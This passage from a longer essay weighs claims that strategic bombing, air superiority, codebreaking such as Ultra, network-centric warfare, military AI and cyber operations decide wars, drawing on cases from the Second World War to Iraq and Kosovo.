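| Their output of aviation gasoline, tons a month | 175,000 | 5,000 |

Unlike at Schweinfurt, the bombers kept coming back. Leuna, the largest plant, resumed partial production about ten days after the first raid, and its workers repaired it again after most of the later raids. It took 22 attacks and 18,328 tons of bombs to hold its average output to 9 percent of capacity. Douhet had calculated that 20 tons would destroy everything in a circle 500 meters across. Leuna took far more bombs than his figure implied, partly because only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precise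 targets landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

Allied aircraft also attacked railways and canals from September 1944. Weekly freight car loadings fell from about 900,000 in August to 214,000 in early March 1945, and factories and power stations ran out of coal. German tank production peaked in December 1944, but the army could no longer fuel the tanks. Early in 1945 Soviet forces overran some 1,200 German tanks massed on the Vistula without the gasoline to move.

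The Survey judged Allied air power "decisive in the war in Western Europe". It also reported that the effects of Germany's economic collapse had not fully reached the front lines when Allied armies overran them. Germany fought on for about a year after losing control of its own airspace, and surrendered with Soviet troops in Berlin. Air superiority was decisive in helping the Allies win their campaigns, but it wasn't enough to end the war by itself.

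About 79,000 American and 79,000 British airmen died in the campaign, along with 305,000 people on the ground in Germany by the Survey's minimum estimate. The strategist Bernard Brodie concluded that the war proved Douhet wrong on almost every important specific point (Dudney 2011, *Douhet*). Douhet's defenders reply that he had counted on poison gas, which neither side dropped on cities in Europe.

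### O'Brien's case for air and sea power

The historian Phillips O'Brien goes further than the Survey in *How the War Was Won* (2015), arguing that the Second World War had no decisive land battles and that air and sea power determined its result.

His argument rests on what the warring countries produced and how they lost it. Aircraft, ships and the weapons used against them made up most of the arms production of every major power except the Soviet Union. According to the Survey, air forces alone took 40 percent of German war production and 35 percent of American. Land battles destroyed only a small part of the arms produced. At the height of the Battle of Kursk in 1943, often called the turning point in the East, Germany lost a few weeks' worth of tank production.

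O'Brien traces most of Germany's and Japan's losses to stages before combat. Bombing prevented factories from building weapons, and attacks on ships and railways kept finished weapons from reaching the front. Fuel shortages cut pilot training short, and the undertrained pilots crashed many aircraft before meeting an enemy. These crashes may help explain a gap that puzzled the Survey. Germany accepted 3,375 new fighters in September 1944, yet only a minority of its new aircraft ever appeared in combat.

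Critics can object that counting by value makes the air war look larger than counting people does, because a bomber costs far more than a rifle. Most German soldiers who died in battle died fighting the Soviet Union, and Germany had to keep millions of men in the East whatever happened in the air. O'Brien makes a strong case that air and sea power did most to reduce German and Japanese fighting strength, but Allied troops still had to occupy Germany before it surrendered.

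### Why Japan surrendered

Japan surrendered before an invasion of its home islands, so its defeat comes closer to what Douhet had in mind. American bombers burned more than sixty Japanese cities in 1945, and a single raid on Tokyo in March killed at least 80,000 people. By late July the bombers met so little opposition that they dropped leaflets naming the cities they might attack next. They flew from Saipan, Tinian and Guam, which American troops had taken in 1944 with the navy's help.

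Japan held out for five months after the Tokyo raid, until the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack in August. The Survey believed that Japan would soon have surrendered without them, and that air supremacy could have supplied enough pressure. But by its own account, Japan's six-member war council split evenly over the Allied terms and remained split after both events. The prime minister used the fear of more atomic bombs to bring in the emperor, who decided to surrender.

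Historians disagree about which shock mattered most:

- Sadao Asada (1998) emphasized the atomic bombs, partly because they let army leaders blame defeat on enemy science instead of their own failure.
- Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), gave more weight to the Soviet attack and the loss of Moscow as a possible mediator.
- The political scientist Robert Pape, whose work on Vietnam came up earlier, argued that the blockade, the coming invasion and the Soviet advance convinced Japan's leaders that they could not defend the home islands.

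The two bombs and the Soviet attack came too close together for the timing to show which led Japan to surrender. There is stronger evidence that burning cities was not enough. Japan's leaders had accepted the burning for months, and the council members who held out in August were still arguing about terms, not civilian deaths.

The atomic bomb partly rescued Douhet's theory. The Survey estimated that it would have taken 220 bombers carrying 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs to match the one bomb dropped on Hiroshima. According to Dudney, Brodie thought the atomic bomb had corrected Douhet's gravest error, which was to overestimate the damage each ton of bombs would do. The bomb also made command of the air less necessary because, as Schelling saw, a country could now devastate its enemy without winning first.

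### Pape's test of coercive bombing

The best-known study of when bombing works as coercion is Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996). It examines 33 strategic air campaigns between 1917 and 1991 and distinguishes four ways bombing might make an enemy yield.

| Mechanism | What the bombers attack | Why the enemy might yield |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Cities and the civilian economy | People suffer until they or their government want peace |
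| Risk | Similar targets, a few at a time | The government fears worse damage later |
| Denial | Forces, supplies and arms production | Its plan for the war can no longer succeed |
| Decapitation | Leaders and their communications | The leaders die, lose power or can't direct the war |

For each case, Pape judged how vulnerable the target's civilians were, how vulnerable its military strategy was, and whether the target gave in. He counted coercion as successful only if the target made concessions while it could still have continued to fight. Bombing had helped to defeat Germany by 1945, but he counted the case as a failure of coercion because Germany's leaders fought on until the Allies had conquered the country.

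Pape found that denial accounted for nearly all the successes. Punishment rarely worked, because modern nations will accept heavy losses for important aims and civilians under attack usually turn to their government for help. Risk did even worse, since it threatened the same kind of harm in smaller amounts. Decapitation failed because leaders are hard to find and their successors often continue the war.

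Vietnam makes a useful comparison because the United States bombed the same country in two different kinds of war. From 1965 to 1968, American aircraft bombed the North to make it stop supporting the war in the South. The communist forces in the South were fighting mostly as guerrillas and needed only a few dozen tons of outside supplies a day, which the bombing could not cut off. In 1972 the North launched a conventional invasion, which needed fuel and ammunition for its tanks and artillery. American bombing could cut off those supplies, and Hanoi made concessions.

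Denial is limited because an enemy yields only what it no longer expects to hold, so an attacker that wants territory usually has to be nearly able to take it. On this account, bombing can shorten the end of a war, but the attacker still needs most of the forces required to win outright.

Barry Watts, a retired American air force officer, argued that Pape's coding reduced long, confused campaigns to a few numbers that the evidence could not support. Bombing a railway, for example, hurts both civilians and the army, and deciding which effect influenced the enemy takes judgment. John Warden, an American colonel who drew up the first plan for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, replied that precision weapons had made most of the older cases a poor guide. Others objected to Pape's strict test of success, since a campaign that gets half of what the attacker wanted has still achieved something.

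John Mearsheimer, who had also counted blockades, found fourteen cases in which a great power tried to coerce another country by strategic bombing, five against other great powers and nine against weaker states. The last, Kosovo in 1999, was the only one in which he thought bombing might have succeeded by itself, and he was cautious about that one. Some advocates of air power accept a similar point. *A Short History of "Decisiveness"* (2010), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, concedes that air power has seldom won without surface forces but insists that it has often been decisive.

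### The Gulf War, 1991

The war to expel Iraq from Kuwait was a favorable test for air power. The American-led coalition quickly gained control of the air, and more than a hundred Iraqi aircraft fled to Iran. The coalition then bombed Iraq and its army for over five weeks before sending in ground forces, which took Kuwait in about 100 hours. Many observers concluded that the air campaign had already won the war. (Others drew lessons about information, which belong to the next chapter of the argument.)

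Warden's original plan had concentrated on Iraq's leaders, communications, electricity and other central targets. Bombing these targets did not produce a coup or make Saddam Hussein withdraw. Attacks on the army in Kuwait had a clearer effect. They cut off supplies and destroyed many vehicles, and large numbers of Iraqi conscripts deserted. Two days before the ground offensive, Iraq accepted a Soviet proposal that it leave Kuwait within three weeks and that the United Nations lift its sanctions. The United States rejected the conditions and demanded that Iraq withdraw within one week.

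Pape attributed the Iraqi offer to coercion by denial. Saddam had hoped that heavy American casualties in a ground war would force a compromise, and the bombing had made his army too weak to inflict them. But half a million American troops and their allies were across the border, and without them Iraq would have had less reason to care about the state of its army.

The political scientist Daryl Press (2001) doubted that the air campaign had made much difference even to the ground war. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, kept much of its equipment, moved to meet the attack and fought. It lost badly because the Americans had better tanks, sights and crews. If Press is right, the coalition would have won on the ground after a much shorter air campaign, though perhaps with more casualties.

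Both accounts agree that the coalition achieved its stated aim of freeing Kuwait, but that Saddam stayed in power and crushed the revolts that followed. American and British aircraft then patrolled parts of Iraq for twelve years without removing him.

### Kosovo, 1999

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to make it stop attacking ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo and accept a peacekeeping force there. NATO leaders expected a few days of bombing to be enough, but it took 78. In June the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, agreed to withdraw his forces from Kosovo, although no NATO ground troops had fought. Kreuzer is skeptical of most claims for independent air power but accepts that it was arguably the decisive factor in the Yugoslav conflicts of the 1990s.

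NATO never had complete control of the air. Yugoslav crews hid many of their missile launchers and shot down an American F-117 stealth bomber on the fourth night. The missile threat kept most NATO aircraft above 15,000 feet, where pilots had trouble finding small or camouflaged targets. The bombing was also meant to stop expulsions from Kosovo but could not, and Yugoslav forces drove out more than 800,000 people while it continued.

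The bombing also did not destroy the Yugoslav army. American commanders at first claimed that it had destroyed about 120 tanks, but investigators who searched Kosovo after the war found the wrecks of only 14. Denial in Pape's sense therefore explains the outcome poorly, at least if denial has to come from damaging forces in the field.

Stephen Hosmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, concluded in 2001 that damage to bridges, factories and the electricity supply, and the fear of much worse, did most to persuade Milošević to give in. If he was right, Kosovo was a rare success for punishment or risk. Pape later gave more weight to the threat of a ground invasion, which NATO had begun to discuss seriously. Russia also stopped backing Milošević and helped present NATO's demands to him.

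NATO had meanwhile softened its terms. It dropped a demand for access to all of Yugoslavia, and it put Kosovo under United Nations administration without promising a vote on independence. Milošević could therefore give up the province and still hope to stay in power, and he remained there for another sixteen months.

Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman argued in 2000 that it makes little sense to ask whether air power alone won in Kosovo, because bombing also made the threat of invasion more credible and Russian support less useful, so the separate contributions can't simply be added up. The objection is fair, but Kosovo is still the best example before 2000 of a side turning control of the air into a political result without a ground campaign of its own. The conditions were unusually good, since the world's strongest alliance was fighting a small, isolated state without nuclear weapons over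 a single province.

### What the statistics show

Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, tested several of these ideas on every attempt at coercion by air power they could identify from 1917 to 1999, including threats as well as campaigns. They counted 53 cases, of which 19 (36 percent) succeeded, as quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013).

They used a probit model, a standard method for estimating how different factors change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Their main findings support Pape:

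- Success was more likely when the target's military was more vulnerable.
- Greater civilian vulnerability had no detectable effect.
- Democracies and dictatorships were about equally likely to give in.
- Success was less likely when the attacker demanded a change of leadership.

The last result fits both Iraq and Kosovo. But a study of only 53 cases can easily miss a modest effect of civilian suffering. If the cases were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying success rate would run from about 23 to 49 percent.

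Selection bias also makes air power look weaker than it is. Countries that expect to give in to bombing often do so as soon as someone threatens it, perhaps before the threat is public enough for researchers to record. The countries that are actually bombed are therefore disproportionately stubborn. *Understanding the impact of air power*, which introduces a dataset on interstate wars from 1914 to 2003, treats the decision to use air power as a separate subject, a necessary step toward correcting for this bias.

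Other researchers have asked whether control of the air helps countries win wars, which is a broader question than whether bombing coerces. Saunders and Souva (2020), in *Command of the skies*, compiled data on the number, type and technical quality of each country's fighter and attack aircraft to estimate which side would probably gain air superiority in a conflict. In a second study, they used more than eighty sources to identify which side, if either, held air superiority in the decisive battle of conventional wars between 1932 and 2003. Air superiority predicted the winner better than did the type of government, relations between civilian and military leaders, or a general measure of military power.

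This is good evidence that control of the air and victory go together. It's harder to say how much air control contributed to victory, because rich, well-organized states tend to have both good air forces and good armies. The invented figures below show how misleading the simple comparison can be. They cover 200 wars, and the attacker is the stronger side in half of them.

| | Attacker controlled the air | Attacker did not |
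|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacker | Won 72 of 80 (90%) | Won 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Weaker attacker | Won 6 of 20 (30%) | Won 16 of 80 (20%) |

Altogether, attackers with control of the air won 78 wars out of 100, and those without it won 32 out of 100. Among attackers of similar strength, control raises the chance of victory by only 10 percentage points. The other 36 points of the 46-point gap arise because stronger attackers controlled the air four times as often as weaker ones.

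Saunders and Souva accounted for general military power, so they avoided the simplest form of this mistake. But measures of military power mostly count things like soldiers, spending and industrial output. They capture training, leadership and the quality of allies poorly, and these help both in the air and on the ground.

Success on the ground can also help produce air superiority, because a winning army captures airfields, radar stations and fuel. When the Allies advanced through France in 1944, Germany lost many of the radar stations that had warned it of approaching bombers. A researcher who looks only at the decisive battle may find air superiority that resulted partly from earlier victories on land. Using aircraft counts from before the war avoids this problem, but national wealth could still explain both the number of aircraft and the victory.

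Such studies are less informative about wars without a decisive conventional battle. Deptula (2026), in *The Enduring Primacy of Air Superiority in Modern Warfare*, argues that air superiority is more essential to victory than ever because it gives a country freedom to attack and freedom from attack. The United States had a great deal of both in Afghanistan for twenty years, but the Taliban still took Kabul in 2021.

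## Knowing more than the enemy, from wartime codebreaking to the invasion of Iraq

Unlike bombs and blockades, information about an enemy's plans and positions does no damage until someone acts on it, but writers have credited it too with deciding wars. Much of that reputation comes from the Allied codebreakers of the Second World War, whose work stayed secret until the 1970s. Deutsch's *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II* describes the many revelations that followed, including claims that codebreaking might have determined the war's outcome.

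### Reading German codes

Germany enciphered much of its military radio traffic with the Enigma machine, whose settings changed daily and differed from one radio network to another. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, building on earlier Polish work, learned to recover many of these settings. "Ultra" was the codename for intelligence from the more important enemy ciphers. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) gives a well-informed but not detached account of its value, since the historian Harry Hinsley had worked at Bletchley.

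German submarines in the Atlantic reported their positions and received orders by radio. Once codebreakers at Bletchley Park broke the naval Enigma in June 1941, the British could steer convoys around the submarines. From March through June, submarines had sunk an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month. They averaged 120,000 tons a month for the rest of the year, although Germany had more submarines at sea. Hinsley cites a calculation that the decrypts saved about 350 ships.

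Early in 1942 Germany's Atlantic submarines switched to a new key, which Bletchley could not read until December. Losses on the convoy routes rose sharply that autumn, when German codebreakers were also reading much of the cipher the Allies used to direct convoys. By March 1943 so many submarines were at sea that convoys could not avoid them all, even with good intelligence. The Allies then used Ultra to help hunt the submarines with the aircraft, radar and escorts that won the campaign that spring. Hinsley gives Ultra sole credit for the successful rerouting of convoys, but calls it one of several causes of the 1943 victory.

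The Mediterranean shows even more clearly how much the value of information depends on having weapons to act on it. From mid-1941 Bletchley read the Italian cipher for ships supplying the German general Erwin Rommel in North Africa. British forces, many of them based on Malta, used the decrypts to find the ships, and the share they sank rose from 20 to 50 percent around the time of a British offensive that November. Germany then sent more aircraft and submarines, which put Malta out of action as a base. Bletchley was still reading the cipher, but the decrypts were of little use without forces nearby to attack the ships. After Malta recovered in 1942, sinkings rose again, and Rommel ran short of fuel.

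In May 1941, the British had full details of the German plan to attack Crete early enough to prepare. They inflicted heavy losses but still lost the island. The family of the British commander, Bernard Freyberg, later said he could not reinforce a vital airfield for fear of revealing the source of his information. The historian Antony Beevor argued that Freyberg had misread the decrypts and was watching the coast for a large seaborne landing.

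Whatever happened on Crete, secrecy limited what the Allies could do with Ultra. If the Germans had suspected that Enigma was insecure, they could have changed it and stopped Bletchley from reading it for months. Few commanders received Ultra, and they generally needed another plausible source before acting on it. The British often flew a reconnaissance aircraft within sight of a supply convoy before attacking, so that the ships' crews would blame the aircraft.

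Ultra also depended on the enemy using radio. German forces in France communicated mostly by landline until early 1944, so Allied planners had to rely on agents, the French resistance and aerial photographs. By the time of the Normandy landings, they had correctly identified and located nearly all of the 58 German divisions in the west. One of their two important mistakes concerned the exact position of a tank division near Caen, which helped prevent the Allies from taking the city for weeks. Later that year, the Allies suffered setbacks at Arnhem and in the Ardennes that Hinsley thinks they might have avoided by considering Ultra more carefully.

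### Midway

The best-known American success came in June 1942. A team in Hawaii under Joseph Rochefort could read parts of the Japanese navy's main code and learned that the navy planned to attack a place it called AF. Rochefort believed that AF was Midway, a small American atoll. To check, the Americans had Midway report by unencrypted radio that its water plant had broken down. The Japanese soon informed their own forces that AF was short of water.

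Admiral Chester Nimitz therefore had three aircraft carriers waiting when four Japanese carriers arrived. The Americans sank all four and lost one. The codebreakers had supplied the target and approximate date of the Japanese attack, but the pilots still had to find the carriers and hit them. The Japanese shot down most of the 41 torpedo bombers from the American carriers, and none of the bombers' torpedoes did any damage. One group of dive-bombers never found the enemy. Another found the carriers after its commander followed a lone Japanese destroyer, and within minutes dive-bombers had set three carriers on fire. With worse luck, the Americans could have lost the battle even with the same intelligence.

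### How much codebreaking shortened the war

Hinsley rejects the claim that Ultra won the war. Britain survived until June 1941 with little help from it and, as far as he knew, the Soviet Union survived the first German offensives with none. He thinks that once the United States joined in December 1941, the Allies would have won without it.

Hinsley argues that Ultra shortened the war. Without it, Rommel would probably have taken Egypt in 1942, and the Allies would have needed at least another year to conquer North Africa. Submarines would have delayed the buildup for an invasion of France, which might have had to wait until 1946. In a talk the following year, he suggested that the war could have lasted two to four years longer.

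This estimate depends on a long chain of events that never happened. The Allies might have responded to heavier shipping losses by moving more aircraft to the Atlantic. The United States had atomic bombs ready by August 1945, and Soviet armies might have reached Berlin without an Allied landing in France. Hinsley raises the bomb and the eastern front and says historians cannot answer such questions. His case that Ultra shortened the war is strong, but the number of years is a guess.

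### The American theory of the 1990s

Codebreakers mostly learned what enemies told one another. In the 1990s, American officers hoped to watch the enemy's forces directly. Satellites, drones and airborne radar were improving, and the 1991 Gulf War had shown what guided bombs could do once someone had found a target. Admiral William Owens, then the second-highest-ranking American officer, wanted to link sensors, headquarters and weapons into a "system of systems". He spoke of watching an area 200 miles on each side, day and night, in any weather.

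*Dominant Battlespace Knowledge*, a collection edited by Libicki and Johnson (1995), considered what would follow if American forces could see almost everything important on a battlefield nearly as it happened. It treated understanding the picture and acting on it as a further problem. *Information Dominance* (Libicki, 1997) defined that term as enough superiority in information "to afford its possessors military dominance". This makes it true by definition that information dominance wins battles, but leaves open how much better a side's information has to be and against which enemies no advantage in information would be enough.

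*Network Centric Warfare* (Cebrowski and Garstka, 1998), by an American admiral and a Pentagon technical adviser, was the most influential version of this idea. According to a summary by AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, the Pentagon later told Congress that networks help forces share information, which gives them a better common picture of the situation. This lets them coordinate and decide faster, which makes them much more effective.

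Suppose a drone spots a column of enemy tanks. In an older army, the report might pass up through several headquarters before an order came down to the artillery. In a networked force, every nearby unit sees the tanks on the same map, and the best-placed battery fires. Cebrowski and Garstka called this "self-synchronization": units coordinate among themselves without waiting for detailed orders. If this worked, a smaller army could do the job of a larger one, because its commander could concentrate fire from scattered units without first gathering them in one place. *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, a booklet from the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, made this idea of massing effects without massing forces central to the theory.

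Cebrowski and Garstka took some of their evidence from business, including Metcalfe's law, the idea that a network's value grows roughly with the square of its size. A network of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, so 10 members have 45 links and 100 have 4,950. But most of those links may carry nothing useful, and connecting an artillery battery to more units doesn't give it more shells.

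They also hoped for "lock-out", in which early, rapid successes would leave the enemy with no workable options, much as the VHS videotape format shut out Betamax. Hammes, an American Marine colonel, took them to mean that enemies would be so outmatched that they would have to submit, and in *War Isn't A Rational Business* he objected to the comparison with business. A company that loses a market can sell something else, but a government facing overthrow has more reason to keep fighting, and it may not have to fight in the way its enemy expects.

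In Millennium Challenge, a large American military exercise in 2002, a retired Marine general named Paul Van Riper commanded the imaginary enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid electronic surveillance, and his forces sank 16 American ships in a simulated surprise attack. The organizers restored the ships and restricted what he could do next. They had other things to test, so the exercise was not a fair trial of the whole theory, but it gave an early warning that an enemy could communicate without giving the network anything to intercept.

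### Afghanistan, 2001 and 2002

In October 2001 the United States attacked Afghanistan, where the Taliban government was sheltering al Qaeda. Small teams of American special forces worked with Afghan militias and directed bombs onto Taliban positions. The Taliban lost Kabul within six weeks and their last major city in December. In *Winning With Allies*, Andres, Wills and Griffith (2005) wrote that about fifty special forces personnel had done what planners thought would take 50,000 American ground troops.

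*Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare* (Biddle 2002) examined how the fighting had gone. Stephen Biddle, then at the U.S. Army War College, drew on 46 interviews and visited the terrain. In October many Taliban fighters stood on ridgelines and left their vehicles in the open. At Bishqab, American observers could spot them from 8 to 10 kilometers away. Bombs easily destroyed such targets.

The defenders soon adapted. By October 22, American teams were seeing vehicles camouflaged with mud. Al Qaeda's foreign fighters, who were generally better trained than the Afghan Taliban, dug covered positions, spread out and limited their radio use. At Bai Beche on November 5, the Americans knew the extent of a trench system but could not locate everyone in it. They had bombed it for more than two days, but enough defenders survived to stop the first attack by the Americans' Afghan allies, who broke through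 later that day. Most Taliban defections in the north came after this defeat, so Biddle regards them as an effect of military failure and not its cause.

The most demanding test of the sensors was Operation Anaconda in March 2002. The Americans concentrated every available means of surveillance on an area about ten kilometers square, but found fewer than half of the al Qaeda positions there before ground troops made contact. Five large guided bombs had left craters all around one command post, but its defenders kept fighting until American infantry overran them.

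Suppose sensors find half of an enemy's positions and bombs destroy 80 percent of those. Then 60 percent of all the positions survive. Even if the bombs never missed, 50 percent would survive, because accuracy doesn't help against positions nobody has found.

Biddle argued that such cover is common outside Afghanistan too. On one battlefield in Normandy, woods and built-up areas now occupy only 26 percent of the land, but more than 80 percent of the one-kilometer squares on the map contain some. He found that the surest way to locate hidden defenders was to advance on something they had to defend, which forced them to shoot. This method requires soldiers who can survive the defenders' fire and then attack.

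In December 2001 the Americans had too few troops at Tora Bora, in the mountains near Pakistan, to block the escape routes. An article from the History News Network explains that surveillance could not make up for this shortage. Many al Qaeda fighters got away, probably including Osama bin Laden.

Andres and his colleagues thought military planners had been too quick to dismiss the Afghan model, since it worked again with Kurdish allies in northern Iraq. They were right that it required few Americans. An enemy who scatters and hides also has trouble moving supplies or massing for a counterattack, so sensors and bombers can help even when they miss most of their targets. Biddle did not deny this. In a later article, *Allies, Airpower, and Modern Warfare*, he argued that the model works where the local allies are about as skilled and motivated as their enemies. Both sides accept that someone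 has to fight on the ground, but they disagree about how good those troops must be.

### Iraq, 2003

The invasion of Iraq seemed to support the theory even more strongly. A fairly small American-led force overthrew Saddam Hussein in 21 days of fighting, and fewer than one in 2,300 of its troops were killed in action. Biddle, the defense analyst Andrew Krepinevich and the retired general Robert Scales tried to explain the result at a hearing in October 2003, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003).

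Krepinevich gave considerable weight to precision and information. His figures show how much American air operations had changed since the previous war against Iraq.

| | 1991 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical strike aircraft | about 1,600 | 640 |
| Share able to use guided weapons | 20% | nearly all |
| Unguided bombs dropped | 210,000 | 5,000 |

The Americans needed fewer aircraft. But the Iraqi army had also grown weaker, and Krepinevich himself thought the German army of 1940 could have beaten it. He added that the United States had already committed about 80 percent of its airborne surveillance equipment, and that sending the rest would not have improved coverage much.

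Biddle put more emphasis on Iraqi incompetence. Before the war, many people feared that Saddam would burn Iraq's oil fields, and some credited the speed of the invasion with preventing it. But in the key parts of the southern Rumaila field, the Iraqis had prepared only 22 of 250 wells for demolition, and set off charges at nine. They held the northern Kirkuk field for more than three weeks after the invasion began and destroyed none of its wells.

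Iraqi soldiers also shot badly and chose positions that left them exposed to American weapons. Biddle argued that the lopsided result required both American technology and this gap in skill. Earlier armies with similar advantages in skill had not won with so few losses, and in Afghanistan the same technology had worked much less well against al Qaeda's better fighters. The comparison is persuasive, but two short wars are not enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

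American units did not all have the same information. On April 3 an American battalion holding a bridge over the Euphrates near Baghdad fought off several thousand Iraqi troops and their tanks. Its commander, Ernest Marcone, later told the journalist David Talbot that he had received almost no warning from the sensor network. Headquarters in the rear had much better information, but fast-moving units often could not receive it.

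An army could also have good information about the wrong enemy. Scales described an officer who knew the location of nearly every tank in the Iraqi division ahead of him. But his soldiers met men with rifles and rocket-propelled grenades, many of them in pickup trucks. He reached Baghdad with plenty of antitank ammunition but no machine-gun bullets. American special forces hidden in the cities helped by warning arriving units that the tanks were empty and the danger came from irregular fighters.

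### After Baghdad fell

About 140 American troops died in Iraq before President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat on May 1, 2003. More than 4,300 died there over the next eight and a half years. The strategist Metz observes that American leaders had not expected a long war against insurgents. They had too few troops to police a country of about 25 million people. In May the occupation authorities disbanded the Iraqi army, which put hundreds of thousands of trained men out of work.

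Destroying Saddam's army had brought down the old government, but it could not make Iraqis accept a new one. It also removed most of the targets American sensors were good at finding. From the air, a man burying a bomb beside a road looks much like a man repairing the road. Krepinevich told the House Armed Services Committee that once fighters give up uniforms and regular units, no number of sensors makes it easy to tell friend from enemy. Even when soldiers identify insurgents in a crowded street, shooting at them may kill civilians and create more insurgents.

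Information became more useful later in the Iraq war. In 2007 the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the United States, began to combine intercepts with satellite images and reports from raids. This got information to troops in hours or minutes instead of days or weeks. Violence fell steeply that year, but the United States had also sent about 30,000 more troops, and many Sunni tribes had changed sides. Biddle and two colleagues concluded in 2012 that the reinforcements and the tribal revolt had both been necessary. Former insurgents could name their old comrades, and American troops could protect those who did. The success did not last, and in 2014 the Islamic State, which had grown out of al Qaeda's Iraqi branch, captured the city of Mosul.

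### Analytic superiority and decision-space

Advocates of military AI now make claims much like those of the 1990s, but they focus more on processing information than on collecting it. Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, want the United States to pursue "analytic superiority". They mean the advantage a military gets by collecting data, building models from it and putting those models into working systems, while preventing the enemy from doing the same.

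Grossman and Goldman answer one of the main objections to network-centric warfare by arguing that a model gives no military advantage until it is part of a system that acts. In their example, a model guides a drone toward a tank, and success is judged by whether the drone hits it. They therefore prefer an adequate model in service to a better one in a laboratory.

They also expect the enemy to respond, by corrupting data, breaking into computers or finding a different technical approach. In 2024, for instance, Ukraine used image-tracking software to get drones past Russian jamming, and by 2025 Russia was controlling drones through fiber-optic cables, which can't be jammed.

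AI is less useful against concealment. Software may recognize a camouflaged truck that a tired analyst would miss, or connect faint signs of activity over several weeks. But it needs some trace to detect, and al Qaeda's fighters in 2002 hid under rock, kept off the radio and traveled in small groups dressed like local herdsmen. Grossman and Goldman acknowledge that good data about warfare is scarce. They explain how AI could improve functions such as targeting and supply, but not how those improvements would make an enemy government surrender or an occupied population cooperate.

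In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026), Elise Annett, a researcher at the National Defense University, argues that the American military should treat "decision-space" as a domain of war. AI would filter information, arrange options and speed up commitments, leaving the enemy with fewer and more predictable choices. Annett expects differences in the quality and speed of decisions to be decisive.

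This is close to Cebrowski and Garstka's lock-out and has the same gap. AI can narrow the options that a commander's own staff presents, but narrowing the enemy's options usually takes forces that can block a road, sink a ship or threaten something the enemy values. It is also hard to tell who controls a decision-space. Annett recommends developing ways to measure the quality of decisions, and a military would need such measures to know whether it was winning.

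Annett and Giordano (2026) deal better with deception in an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. They warn that relying on AI gives enemies new ways to mislead commanders, by corrupting data or manipulating models. Commanders who decide faster on false information may only make the mistake sooner.

Speed matters most when the enemy has to respond at once, as an Iraqi division did when American tanks approached Baghdad. The insurgents who came afterward could usually choose when to fight. If American troops reacted quickly in one district, the insurgents could hide their weapons and wait for the patrols to leave.

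## Cyberspace before capable AI agents, 1993 to early 2026

The word "cyberwar" became popular in the same decade as network-centric warfare. In *Cyberwar Is Coming!* (1993), John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt predicted wars in which "neither mass nor mobility will decide outcomes". They expected the side that knew more to have a decisive advantage, because it could see through the fog of war while keeping its enemy in it. They were thinking mostly about information and organization, and one of their models was the Mongol army, whose mounted messengers kept its scattered columns in touch.

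Most people now use "cyberwar" to mean attacks on computer networks. In Heise's interview *Be Prepared*, Arquilla compared such attacks with early air power, which theorists hoped to use either to win battles or to strike an enemy's homeland without first beating its forces. He expected cyberwar to change battles as much as aircraft had, and regretted that its use in battle got less attention than strikes on the homeland.

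### Can anyone control cyberspace?

The U.S. Air Force added cyberspace to its mission statement in 2005, alongside air and space. In 2008 the Pentagon discovered Russian intruders in its classified networks, and in 2010 it set up Cyber Command to defend American military networks and attack foreign ones. NATO recognized cyberspace as a domain in 2016. American forces have had the authority to run cyber operations as a traditional military activity since 2018, according to *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026).

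Calling cyberspace a domain suggested that a military could win superiority there, as it could in the air. Libicki rejected the comparison in *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), a study for the Air Force. A bomber crew can sometimes fight its way to a target, but hackers cannot force their way into a computer. They need a flaw, such as a bug in the software, a weak password or an employee who opens a malicious attachment. A defender who fixes the flaw or unplugs the machine shuts them out, but large organizations never manage to fix every flaw and often cannot unplug their most important systems.

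The owners of a network can also rebuild it by wiping machines, restoring data from backups and changing how everything connects, so an attacker's map of the network may be useless a month later. A successful attack is also harder to repeat, because the defender learns from it where to look. Libicki warned that a method may stop working "precisely because it did work today".

The word "superiority" also fits cyberspace poorly, because each military runs its own networks, whereas air forces fight over the same sky. American and Chinese hackers could be deep inside each other's systems while both countries went on using their computers, and it would be hard to say which side was superior. According to a summary in the trade magazine Government Technology, Libicki concluded that cyberwar can bother an enemy but not disarm it.

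Despite these objections, a state may be able to deny an enemy the use of a particular network for a few hours or days, which is sometimes enough for a military operation.

### Borrowing from the sea and the air

Several officers and teachers at American military colleges thought Corbett offered a better model than the air force manuals. In *A Cyber Fleet in Being* (2014), Alan Meadows, an Air Force major, started from Corbett's point that nobody can own the open sea. Most of the internet likewise belongs to neutral parties whom no military can expel. Meadows therefore recommended local control of choke points, such as the place where a military network joins the public internet. At one unguarded choke point, a hobbyist in Britain had been able to watch live video from an American Predator drone over Afghanistan because nobody had encrypted the link.

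Meadows also wanted a "cyber fleet in being", an outnumbered defensive force that would disrupt attackers outside its own networks before they were ready. Like Corbett, Meadows thought this could buy time but not win.

*Some Principles of Cyber Warfare* (Crowell, 2017) argued that code matters only when it reaches a machine or a person, just as a ship's cargo matters only when it reaches land. Richard Crowell, who taught at the Naval War College, distinguished cyber control, cyber denial and disputed control, and quoted Corbett's view that neither side normally commands the sea.

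Local and temporary control withstands Libicki's objections better than the other borrowed ideas. Choke points are a weaker analogy because a network's owner can reroute traffic, while geography fixes the position of a strait such as Dover. Torrington's fleet in being restrained the French in 1690 partly because they knew where it was, but a hidden intrusion restrains nobody, and an enemy who learns of it will remove it.

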